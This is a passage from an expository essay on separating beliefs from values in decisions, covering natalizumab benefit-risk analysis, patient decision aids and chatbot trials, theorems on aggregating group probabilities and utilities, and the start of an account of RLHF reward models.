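To test the result, they doubled the PML rate to 3 per 1,000 and raised its weight about sixfold, and the drug still came out ahead. PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* describes the higher weight as the one implied by the withdrawal. That inference is doubtful. The manufacturer suspended the drug, so the weight would not be the regulators'. Also, nobody yet knew how common PML was, so a company with exactly the patients' values might have stopped treatment while it found out whether the rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20.

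The result is also robust only for an average patient, and the weight on PML matters mainly for patients at higher risk. In the highest-risk group, where the risk is 11 per 1,000, doubling that weight would be enough for the drug to score below a placebo in the simpler model, assuming its other effects stayed the same. With the sixfold weight, it would score far below. The project's other model makes the drug look better because it counts every relapse instead of every patient who has one. In that model, the drug and the placebo are nearly tied at the same risk and the sixfold weight. For patients without antibodies, almost any plausible weight favors the drug.

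### Whose preferences counted?

The model could not have influenced the decisions it covered, because the representatives gave their weights in September 2011, after the European approval in 2006 and a second review that ended in January 2010. Nixon and colleagues say they did not intend to revisit either decision. By separating beliefs from preferences, the analysts documented a possible justification for keeping the drug, based on the values of two people. They had asked these two people to take the regulator's perspective on behalf of patients, but the two felt unable to and gave their own values instead.

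For the actual review of natalizumab, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sent written questions to patients' organizations in 2009. It took account of patients' views but did not turn them into weights. Its committee concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks for people with highly active disease and few alternatives, and it asked for clearer warnings about PML.

The antibody findings affected regulation more visibly. According to MDedge, the FDA warned in January 2012 that a positive antibody test meant a higher risk of PML. Doctors and patients then had to decide whether to take that risk. *A decade of natalizumab and PML* criticizes this as a "rather silent" transfer of risk to them. Leaving the choice to individuals makes sense when their tolerance for risk varies so much, but it works only if they understand their own risk. In one study covered by *A systematic review to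 explore patients’ MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge*, 51.5% of patients underestimated the risk of PML after two years of treatment.

In *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason*, Krämer, Tenberge and colleagues (2017) report that progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) was not becoming less common, even though doctors could now sort patients by risk. They studied 699 patients and 99 physicians and concluded that a patient's objective risk was probably not the main factor in the decision to continue or stop natalizumab. Patients may have known the danger and accepted it, or they may have misjudged it, and the number of PML cases alone doesn't show which.

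### Current guidance on patient preferences

Regulators have been more willing to set out the facts about a drug than to put numbers on how much each effect matters. According to *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, the EMA judged weighted scoring logical and coherent after a project from 2009 to 2011. But the agency adopted a descriptive framework and added a table of each drug's effects to its assessment reports.

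New international guidance would make studies of patients' values more routine. In November 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, issued a draft called E22 on how to design, conduct, analyze and submit such studies. The final version is expected in 2027, according to ISPOR's *ICH E22*. The FDA published the draft for comment in the United States as *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026), and its recommendations are not binding. Pignatti's EMA presentation, *ICH E22 Update on draft Technical Document; from public consultation to finalisation* (2026), lists possible uses for these studies, including choosing what a trial should measure and informing decisions about benefits and risks.

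It is less clear how much the studies should count. The comments published by the EMA include a request for more explanation of how companies and regulators should use the findings. *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports questions about whether results from one region can apply in another, and one industry group's call to include caregivers. With natalizumab, a company could have cited the 0.38% figure and an opponent the one-in-a-million figure, both of which came from people with MS.

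## Patient decision aids in the clinic

A patient considering natalizumab has to find out how likely PML is for someone like her, and then decide how much of that risk she would accept. For many other treatments, patients can work through both steps with a decision aid. This is a booklet, video or website that sets out the benefits and harms of each option, then helps the patient think about which matter most to her. Unlike regulators' preference studies, which average over many patients, a decision aid is for one person making one choice. Researchers have run more than 200 randomized trials of these aids, the largest body of controlled evidence on presenting facts and asking about values separately.

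### An aid for early prostate cancer

PeaceHealth's *Prostate Cancer* is an online aid for men whose cancer hasn't spread outside the prostate and is unlikely to grow fast. They can have surgery or radiation now, or choose active surveillance, which means regular blood tests, examinations and biopsies, with treatment only if the cancer grows.

The first screen gives the facts. In one long study of men on surveillance, about 24 in 100 had moved to another treatment after 5 years, 36 after 10 and 45 after 15. In other studies, between 3 and 9 in 100 switched because of anxiety, without any change in their cancer. The risk of dying from the cancer is very low and about the same whichever option a man chooses. On the second screen, he can compare the options side by side and read four personal stories, two from men who waited and two from men who chose treatment.

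The third screen has the heading "What matters most to you?" For each of three pairs of statements, the man marks which one is more important to him or that they are equally important. He can also add his own reasons.

| For surveillance | Against surveillance |
|---|---|
| Wanting to put off surgery or radiation | Wanting to be rid of the cancer right away |
| Being willing to risk the cancer growing | Worrying that it will grow during the wait |
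| Worrying about coping with side effects | Being willing to deal with side effects |

The patient then marks which way he is leaning. On the fifth screen he answers three factual questions, including whether immediate treatment would help him live longer, and rates how sure he feels. The final summary shows his leaning next to the facts he understood and the ones he should review.

That summary could help a doctor understand why a man leans toward surgery. If he thinks it will help him live longer, his leaning may rest on a mistake that the doctor can correct. If he knows it won't and wants surgery anyway, more facts are unlikely to change his mind. Ralph, one of the men in the stories, chose treatment because he could not live with the uncertainty of waiting. The quiz would be better placed before the values questions, because otherwise a man who has misunderstood the facts will answer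 those questions based on his mistake.

The values questions also contain beliefs. One man may worry about the cancer growing because he thinks growth is very likely, while another thinks it unlikely but dreads it, and both will mark the same answer. Wanting to be rid of the cancer right away is nearly the same as choosing surgery, so the doctor learns little from that answer about why a man would choose it. *Differences in treatment choices between prostate cancer patients using a decision aid* describes a Dutch aid with better wording. It pairs the statement "If treatment might be unnecessary, I would rather wait" with the alternative of preferring treatment even if it might be unnecessary. Both statements assume the same fact, so the answer depends more on what the man values.

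PeaceHealth's aid also gives too few facts to calculate an expected utility. It lists erection, bladder and bowel problems as serious side effects of treatment but gives no rates for them. HealthLink BC's *Prostate Cancer*, a version of the same aid for British Columbia, adds that more than 99% of low-risk patients survive the cancer for ten years.

### What the trials found

Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions and compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

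| Outcome | Usual measure | Result with an aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Factual test, scored out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate sense of risk | Share of people who judge a risk about right | 1.94 times as large | 25 | High |
| Unclear values | Patient's own rating, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Match between informed values and choice | Share of people whose choice fits what they said mattered | 1.75 times as large | 21 | Moderate |
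| Regret | Patient's own rating, out of 100 | No clear difference | 22 | High |

Decision aids make people's beliefs more accurate. *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making about coronary heart disease risk reduction* reports a trial in which the share of participants who perceived their own risk correctly rose by 33 percentage points after they viewed the aid.

The match between values and choice is the most relevant result here, and also the least certain. Its confidence interval is fairly wide, from 1.44 to 2.13. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* reports that only about one in ten of the studies measured it. The measure is also ambiguous. If researchers count a match only when the patient is well informed, an aid that taught the facts but didn't address values could raise the score.

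Stacey and colleagues treated patients' choices as a secondary outcome. The aids covered 71 different decisions, so there was no single direction in which they should all shift choices, but the shifts were large in some trials. In a Toronto trial of patients with stable angina, 75% of the control group preferred surgery, compared with 58% of those who used a decision aid.

These trials don't show that separating facts from values is what helps. The control groups mostly got less of both, so the trials measure their combined effect. To test the separation, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only the values part.

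### Does the values exercise add anything?

Some trials have tested a values exercise separately from the rest of the decision aid. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) found 33 articles reporting such tests, covering 43 exercises that ranged from listing pros and cons to discrete choice experiments. People who did an exercise were 4 percentage points less likely to make a choice that conflicted with their stated values (confidence interval 2 to 6 points), a benefit for about one person in 25.

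It looks small next to Cochrane's result. If 40% of patients made a well-matched choice under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 would raise that to 70%, a gain of 30 points. The 40% is illustrative, and the two reviews measured different things in different trials, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit of decision aids comes from the information they provide.

By contrast, a trial by Kennedy and colleagues (2002) found that giving 894 women with heavy periods information alone did not affect which treatment they chose. Adding an interview about what mattered to them led fewer women to have the more invasive treatment. The interviewed women were also more satisfied, which is some evidence that the new choices suited them, although their health improved only minimally.

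Exercises that calculate which option best fits a person's answers did better than other kinds. But if a program shows a woman that surgery fits her answers, and a study counts her choosing surgery as a success, the study is partly measuring whether she took the advice. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between the exercise and the outcome may explain why these exercises did better. They also note that studies of hypothetical decisions heavily influenced their main findings.

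Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that a values clarification exercise improved the match between people's values and choices but did not make them feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. An assistant that asked users whether a conversation had helped them clarify their values could therefore miss a benefit, or presumably report one that did not exist.

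### Doctors' guesses about what patients want

Without a way to ask patients what matters to them, doctors have to guess, and they can be badly wrong. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of those considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did.

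Mulley and colleagues call this kind of error a preference misdiagnosis. They give the example of Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who has a mastectomy on her doctor's advice. She later talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her, and realizes she would have preferred the same. The hospital would have investigated if a laboratory had mixed up her biopsy, but nobody noticed that her doctor had got her preferences wrong.

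German neurologists and their patients differed in how much risk from natalizumab they would accept, which is a difference in values. The breast cancer doctors had false beliefs about *other people's* values, and asking can correct those. Mazur corrected a similar mistake by writing to one of the power line experts, whose opponents had misunderstood what he thought. The breast cancer figures describe patients as a group, so a doctor who guessed 71% might still have understood an individual patient after talking to her. "Top priority" is also a vague measure, because it doesn't specify how much survival a patient would give up to keep her breast.

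Mulley and colleagues propose that doctors start with data on what similar patients want, then refine that guess in conversation while explaining the options. They concede that such data hardly exist, and warn doctors not to assume that anyone is the average patient. A doctor who had memorized the 7% figure but never asked her patients what they wanted would still be wrong about 7 women in 100. Mulley received royalties from decision aids and Elwyn founded a group that produces them, so both had an interest in the problem being serious, although the figures come from other people's research.

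They also cite several trials as evidence that patients choose differently once they are better informed. In one British trial, surgery for abnormal menstrual bleeding fell from 48% to 38%. This appears to be the trial by Kennedy and colleagues, in which information alone made no difference. If so, the interview changed the women's choices, either by helping them discover what they wanted or by influencing it.

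### Preferences that depend on the question

Those two possibilities are hard to tell apart, and this is the main difficulty with the values half of a decision aid. In a trial by Pignone and colleagues (2013), a discrete choice experiment made men considering prostate cancer screening slightly less likely to name the chance of dying as the most important consideration, while rating and ranking the considerations made other men more likely to name it. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened.

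Even the description of the facts can change the answer. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. One version of the question gave these figures:

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
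|---|---|---|
| Die during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Have died by one year | 32 | 23 |
| Have died by five years | 66 | 78 |

Surgery kills some patients immediately, but after five years it leaves 12 more of every 100 alive than the other treatment does. A reasonable person could choose either, depending on how much she values the near future compared with later years. Some participants read the odds as deaths, while others read the same odds as survival: 90 of 100 surgical patients survive treatment, 68 are alive at one year and 34 at five. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% chose surgery when they read about survival and 58% when they read about deaths. The wording also influenced physicians.

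The patient's choice would match whichever preference the decision aid recorded, so the trials' main measure of success would not detect the problem.

McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. On that explanation, people's preferences really do depend on the wording. Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause, that people misread the figures. The deaths are running totals, so the 66 includes the 32, which includes the 10. Some people who read the mortality version added them up, got 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients, and concluded that surgery was the more dangerous option. To test this, they asked 180 students to choose and gave half of them the number of new deaths in each period (10, then 22, then 34).

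| Share choosing surgery | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| New deaths in each period | 73.3% | 71.1% |

The effect of the wording almost disappeared with the clearer numbers. In a further study, 430 people all read about deaths. Only 17% of those who saw running totals chose surgery, compared with 68.5% of those who saw the new deaths in each period. About half of those who saw running totals thought the numbers were wrong.

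So people's mistakes about the facts probably explain at least part of a famous result about unstable preferences. An analyst who saw only their choices could not have known this. Asking them how many patients would be alive after five years, before asking which treatment they wanted, would have revealed the mistakes.

But misreading may not be the whole explanation. The comparison with clearer numbers had only 45 people in each group, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +21 percentage points, which includes the 17-point difference in the original experiment. Another team had found a framing effect even when it gave the deaths separately for each period. McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more popular when they named the treatments than when they left them unidentified, and adding the numbers incorrectly can't easily explain that. People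 may have relied on their own beliefs about surgery, or liked the idea of having the tumor cut out.

### Decision aids built on language models

A chatbot could ask follow-up questions that a booklet can't, such as whether a man worries about his cancer growing because he thinks it likely or because he dreads it. Few trials have tested anything like this. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, observe that relatively few articles on generative AI in health care cover tools for patients.

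The best evidence is about how well patients understand the facts. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomized trial of patients facing a coronary angiogram, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks significantly better than those who had only the usual conversation with a physician, and the two groups were about equally satisfied.

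Two trials published in 2026 measured decisional conflict, a patient's own rating of how uncertain and uninformed she feels and how unclear she is about her values. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, assigned 125 patients to use ChatGPT-4o before their first visit, after it, or not at all. Conflict did not differ between the groups immediately or three months later. But it was low in all of them, which left little room for improvement, and the patients simply asked questions about their main concern. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can help people work out their values.

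In *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with a chatbot that tailored its information to each patient's goals. In a preliminary analysis of 51 patients with hip or knee arthritis, those who used the chatbot scored 8.3 for unclear values, compared with 22.6 for the others. This difference could easily be chance, because the researchers compared many scores and this was one of several with p-values just under 0.05 (p = 0.041). Tailoring also weakens the separation between beliefs and preferences, because patients with different goals may learn different facts.

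A larger trial at Sun Yat-sen University in China is closer to what is needed. According to trials.co, the researchers planned to enroll 836 cataract patients and compare a traditional booklet with a chatbot that gives numerical risks and includes a values exercise. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* lists the trial as completed, but its results appear to be unpublished.

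Other systems have only had early tests with users. Liu, An and Mihalcea (2025), in *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid Following the Ottawa Decision Guide*, turned a standard paper guide into an interactive tool for men with early prostate cancer. It helps them fill gaps in their knowledge, clarify their values and prepare questions for the doctor, and it scored well for usability and accuracy. The system in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* uses a patient's preferences and clinical data to produce up to two treatment plans. A family that disagreed with a plan would need to know whether the model was wrong about the medical facts or about their priorities.

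An AI assistant may misread a patient's priorities. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models clinical cases with different statements of what the patient valued. When the patient wanted more or less aggressive treatment, the models' advice agreed with that direction between 62.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The models' defaults also ranged from 2.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, so patients who never mentioned their values could get different advice from different models. These results are tentative because Basu ran only one trial for each combination of four models, 13 value conditions and two areas of medicine (104 in total), and developers have since released newer models.

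## When separate averages overrule a unanimous group

When a group has to make a choice together, an adviser might ask each member for probabilities and utilities, average the probabilities and the utilities separately, and recommend the option that does best on the two averages. At Glen Canyon, all eight parties favored removing trout upstream, and this method gave the same result. But the method can also lead the adviser to reject an option that every member prefers.

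### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen, here called Carl and Dan, who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back out. Each values winning at 1, losing (which means dying) at −5, and no duel at 0. Each gives himself an 85% chance of winning, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting, and both want to fight.

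| | Chance that Carl wins | Utility if Carl wins | Utility if Dan wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 0.85 | 1 | −5 | 0.10 |
| Dan | 0.15 | −5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Separate averages | 0.50 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, so the duel's value to the group is the average utility, −2. Separate averaging therefore rules out the duel, even though both men want it.

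This holds for any positive weights on the two men's utilities. At a 50% chance of winning, fighting has an expected utility of −2 for each man, so the weighted total is negative.

The adviser could instead work out each man's expected utility first and average at the end, which gives 0.10 and approves the duel. The gap between the two methods has a simple formula. Write $u_i(s)$ for person $i$'s utility for what the option yields in state $s$, and a bar for the average over the $n$ members of the group:

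$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_s P_i(s)\,u_i(s)\;-\;\sum_s \bar P(s)\,\bar u(s)\;=\;\sum_s \mathrm{Cov}\big(P(s),u(s)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when people who like an outcome more than average also tend to think it more likely than average. In the duel it is 1.05 in each state, or 2.1 in total, which is the difference between 0.10 and −2. Motivational bias would produce this pattern, and separate averaging would then usefully cancel some wishful thinking. But the pattern can also arise without bias, because men who have good reason to think they shoot well are more likely to agree to duels.

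### Why cleverer rules fail too

Other ways of combining the answers might approve the duel. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that any such rule still fails somewhere if it has to meet four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all members have the same beliefs, the group has them too.
- The group never picks an option when every member prefers another one.

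The last is a form of the unanimity condition (economists call it the Pareto condition), which requires a group to prefer an option that every member prefers. The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorial about beliefs, meaning that the group always adopts one particular member's probabilities.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) reached a similar result in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. They considered two people who rank options by expected utility, differ in both probabilities and utilities, and agree that at least one outcome is better than another. If a compromise ranking also uses expected utility and respects every strict preference they share, it must be identical to one person's ranking. In a sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, they found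 that even with state-dependent utility, compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

A short calculation shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose two people agree on the best and worst of three prizes, which we score 1 and 0, but give the middle prize utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$. They give rain tomorrow probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, if a group follows expected utility and is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. He assumed that everyone agreed on the odds, but the algebra carries over to bets on rain if the options can include lotteries. Let the weights be $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and consider three options:

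1. The best prize if it rains and the worst if not. The group's value for this is its probability of rain, so that probability must be $\alpha p_1+(1-\alpha)p_2$.
2. The middle prize for certain. The group's utility for it must be $\alpha u_1+(1-\alpha)u_2$.
3. The middle prize if it rains and the worst if not. By expected utility, the group's value is the product of the two averages above. By Harsanyi's result, it is $\alpha p_1u_1+(1-\alpha)p_2u_2$.

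The two values for the third option differ by

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)(p_1-p_2)(u_1-u_2)$$

which is the covariance again. It is zero only if the two people have the same probability, or the same utility, or one of them has all the weight.

The conflict can be very small. In the town with the wetland, Anna put the probability of an outbreak at 0.30 and the utility of the sprayed wetland at 0.80, while Ben put them at 0.10 and 0.75. With equal weights, the expression comes to 0.0025 on a scale where an outbreak lowers utility by 1. The theorems guarantee that some pair of options will produce a conflict, but the group may never face that pair.

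### Spurious unanimity

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought the unanimity condition was the one to give up. His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, uses "spurious unanimity" for cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He points out that the impossibility proofs need the group to respect at least one such agreement and at least one genuine one.

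Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in foreign goods and habits that will end the old way of life, and they would welcome that change. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to fund it. In his view, a bare preference is not a reason, so the organization has to look at people's reasons for wanting the bridge, which contradict each other. He adds that this contradiction doesn't make the bridge a bad idea.

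The swap test, which we used earlier to explain disagreements, can also detect this kind of agreement. With Dan's probabilities and his own utilities, Carl expects 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 5 = −4.1 from the duel and refuses to fight. He also gets −4.1 if he keeps his own probabilities and uses Dan's utilities. The same holds for Dan, so the agreement disappears if the two men have either the same beliefs or the same values.

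Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect, sentimentalists want only the second, and each group accepts the other effect to get the one it wants. Mongin says that this agreement doesn't bind an observer either. That seems too strong, because it would also discount most political compromises, including any at Glen Canyon between people who cared about the chub and people who cared about the dam's electricity. The cynics and sentimentalists know what they are getting, while at least one of the duelists is badly wrong about his chances.

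### Counting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep a unanimity condition but apply it only to options whose possible results have probabilities that everyone agrees on. If Carl and Dan both think a coin is fair, and both are indifferent between two ways of settling their quarrel by tossing it, the group must be indifferent too. But the group need not prefer a duel just because both men do, since they disagree about who would win.

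Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved that a group that follows expected utility meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a linear combination of theirs. Separate averaging is therefore legitimate again, although ruling out negative weights takes further conditions. The condition is about agreed probabilities, but it also constrains how the group handles disputed ones. The proof starts from events that every member thinks are exactly 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if such an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen, so the group must be indifferent too, and its probability must also be 50%. From there, it follows that the group's probability for any event must be a linear function of the members' probabilities.

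They say only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the men's agreement, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Their motive was partly political. They worried that if no one could combine everybody's preferences, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the minority.

Mongin had already raised a problem for this approach by pointing out that agreement about *beliefs* can mislead too. Suppose 1 ball in 20 in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An adviser then asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn was even. For someone who drew a white ball, the total is even only if the other person drew one too, so she says 5%. If both say 5%, the average is 5%. But an adviser who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two and the correct answer is 100%.

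The error disappears if the two people hear each other's answers before giving a final one, because each can then make the same inference. This is a good reason to use procedures like the one in which reef experts saw each other's estimates and revised their own. Likewise, in the duel, if Carl learns that Dan is 85% sure of winning, he should wonder what Dan knows. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two people who start with the same probabilities can't end up with different ones if their updated probabilities are common knowledge between them. Carl and Dan could keep disagreeing only if they started from different assumptions or reasoned badly.

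### The no-betting condition

Applying the unanimity condition only when people agree on probabilities would exclude many sensible deals. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two deals between people who disagree. In the first, two people, each with a dollar, bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One puts the chance at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, so both expect to gain, but no single probability would give both an expected gain. In the second, a computer scientist needs $1 million for a start-up and offers an investor half the profit. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success and he thinks 30%. He stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so the deal is worthwhile to him at any probability above about 18%, and she benefits at any probability above zero. They therefore don't need to disagree for both to accept.

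The no-betting condition separates these cases. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it and there is at least one set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it. The start-up passes, but the oil bet and the duel fail. No single probability would lead both men to duel, because Carl would fight only if his chance of winning were above 5/6, and Dan only if Carl's chance were below 1/6.

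An adviser that knows people's utilities can check whether shared probabilities exist without knowing what anyone really believes, which helps when people exaggerate their confidence. But the result depends on which states the adviser lists. Suppose it adds a state in which both men miss and become lifelong friends. Neither thinks this is possible, but both would want to fight if they were certain of it, so the duel now passes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge that users of the condition must define the states carefully.

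Another weakness is that two changes can each pass while their combination fails, as Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) showed in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*. In their example, one change needs a shared probability between 1/3 and 2/5 and the next needs one between 3/5 and 2/3. An adviser who approved deals one step at a time could approve a series it would have rejected as a whole.

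They also propose a stricter test: each person must benefit according to everybody's beliefs. For two people, this is the half of the swap test that exchanges probabilities. The start-up passes. But it could fail if the founder also had to work 16 hours a day for three years, because an investor who gave her a 30% chance of success might gladly fund her while thinking she was making a mistake.

Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original condition may be too narrow for people whose uncertainty doesn't fit a single set of probabilities. An adviser can use any version of the condition to decide which agreements to discount, but not to rank the options when people disagree.

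### Averaging beliefs geometrically

Separate averaging has a further problem when new information arrives. Dietrich (2021) shows this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with another version of the duel, in which Dan doesn't mind dying and so values losing at 0. There are three states: Carl is stronger, Dan is stronger, or Dan has a better weapon. Carl's probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and Dan's are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Then both men learn that Dan does not have a better weapon.

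| Expected utility of the duel | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Dan | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Linear average, men update and adviser averages again | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Linear average, adviser updates the old average | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Geometric average, either way | −0.74 | 0.01 |

With linear averages, the adviser opposes the duel if it averages after the news and supports it if it averages before, although the evidence is the same. Dietrich avoids this by averaging utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically. The group's probability for a state is proportional to the product of the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight:

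$$P_0(s)\;\propto\;\prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i},\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

News that rules out some states doesn't change the ratios between the others, either for each member or in this product, so the order no longer matters. Dietrich proves that, except when there are exactly two states, no other kind of rule has all three of that property, smooth change with the members' preferences, and respect for unanimity whenever the members share *all* their beliefs.

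That last requirement is deliberately weaker than the restricted condition above. Suppose everyone in a group strongly believes that Brexit harms the British economy. Some believe it because they think government advisers said so and were telling the truth. Others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The group agrees on the probability that matters, but its members hold contradictory beliefs about what the advisers said and whether it was true.

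Geometric averaging would soon cause an adviser trouble, because the result depends on how the adviser divides up the possibilities. Anna's 0.30 and Ben's 0.10 for an outbreak have a geometric average of 0.18. Suppose the adviser splits "no outbreak" into warm and cool summers. Anna divides her remaining 0.70 into 0.60 for warm and 0.10 for cool, and Ben divides his 0.90 into 0.10 and 0.80. The group's probability of an outbreak rises to 0.25, although neither of them has changed their mind about it. Given their average utilities, spraying is worthwhile above 0.225, so the split changes the recommendation from not spraying to spraying. The linear average is 0.20 with or without the split.

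Dietrich replies that people revise their own probabilities when someone points out new distinctions, so linear averaging isn't stable in practice either. That is true, but the reply doesn't help in this example, where nobody revised their probabilities. A geometric average also lets any member with positive weight rule out a possibility for the whole group. If Ben says that an outbreak has no chance of happening, the group's probability is zero whatever Anna thinks.

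### Is it paternalistic to overrule everyone?

All three replies let an adviser set aside something everyone wants. Neither Carl nor Dan believes his chance of winning is 50%, so an adviser who rejects the duel on that basis relies on an opinion nobody in the group holds. If people may act on tastes that others find strange, they could reasonably ask to act on their own beliefs too.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reject this objection because beliefs can be mistaken in a way that tastes can't. If one person prefers apples and another bananas, neither is wrong, but Carl and Dan can't both have an 85% chance of winning. They find the objection much weaker when an institution such as a pension fund is betting with other people's money. But knowing that someone must be wrong doesn't settle who has the right to decide.

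Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines three judges who must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three oppose damages. Yet each point has a 2–1 majority, so a court that votes point by point would award them. Nehring argues that overruling a unanimous group is hard to justify when its members are pursuing their own interests, but easier when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. By that standard, the duel seems to be Carl and Dan's decision, if we ignore their families and the law. The Bureau of Reclamation, by contrast, had duties to people and fish outside the group.

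A more basic objection is that an observer may not be able to tell which agreements are spurious. Suppose Carl and Dan each put their chance of winning at 50% but regard backing out as a disgrace worth −3. At those odds fighting is worth −2, so both fight, and for the same reasons. Someone who assumed that backing out was worth 0 would wrongly conclude that each man thought his chance was above 83%. Dietrich notes that state-dependent utility creates a similar difficulty, and that some theorists, including Yves Sprumont, respond by rejecting the idea of spurious unanimity. That goes too far for an adviser who can ask people what they believe, but the difficulty is a good reason to ask instead of inferring beliefs from choices.

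### Reporting or combining

An adviser that only reports can tell Carl and Dan that each would refuse to fight if he thought his chance of winning was below 5/6, that they can't both be right, and that each should ask why the other is so confident. It can then leave the decision to them, so it doesn't overrule anyone if they still want to fight.

An adviser that averages the members' beliefs and values separately can explain its recommendation by stating a probability and a value for each outcome, but it will sometimes oppose what everyone wants. If it averages their final expected utilities instead, it will never oppose a unanimous group, but it will have no coherent explanation for its advice. In the duel, it would report a score of 0.10. If it also said that each man had a 50% chance of winning, that score would make sense only if it valued one man killing the other at 0.10, when the average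 of their own values is −2. The adviser can avoid both problems by adopting one member's probabilities and utilities throughout, but then it takes sides.

A system that drafts a statement for a whole group faces a similar choice, since people can endorse the same sentence for incompatible reasons. If only the members bear the consequences and they have heard each other's reasons, there is a strong case for respecting their agreement. An adviser has better grounds for recommending against what they all want when they are deciding for others, but it should say that it is doing so and show which averages led to its recommendation.

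## Preference labels used to train language models

An adviser could have asked Carl and Dan to estimate their chances of winning, but developers who train language models on human feedback usually collect only choices. They show a person two outputs for the same request and record which one the person prefers. Each choice is a preference label, and training on these labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

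### From choices to a reward model

Developers first use the labels to fit a reward model, a program that gives any output a score. They assume that people usually pick the output with the higher score, but not always. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the chance that a rater picks $A$ is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

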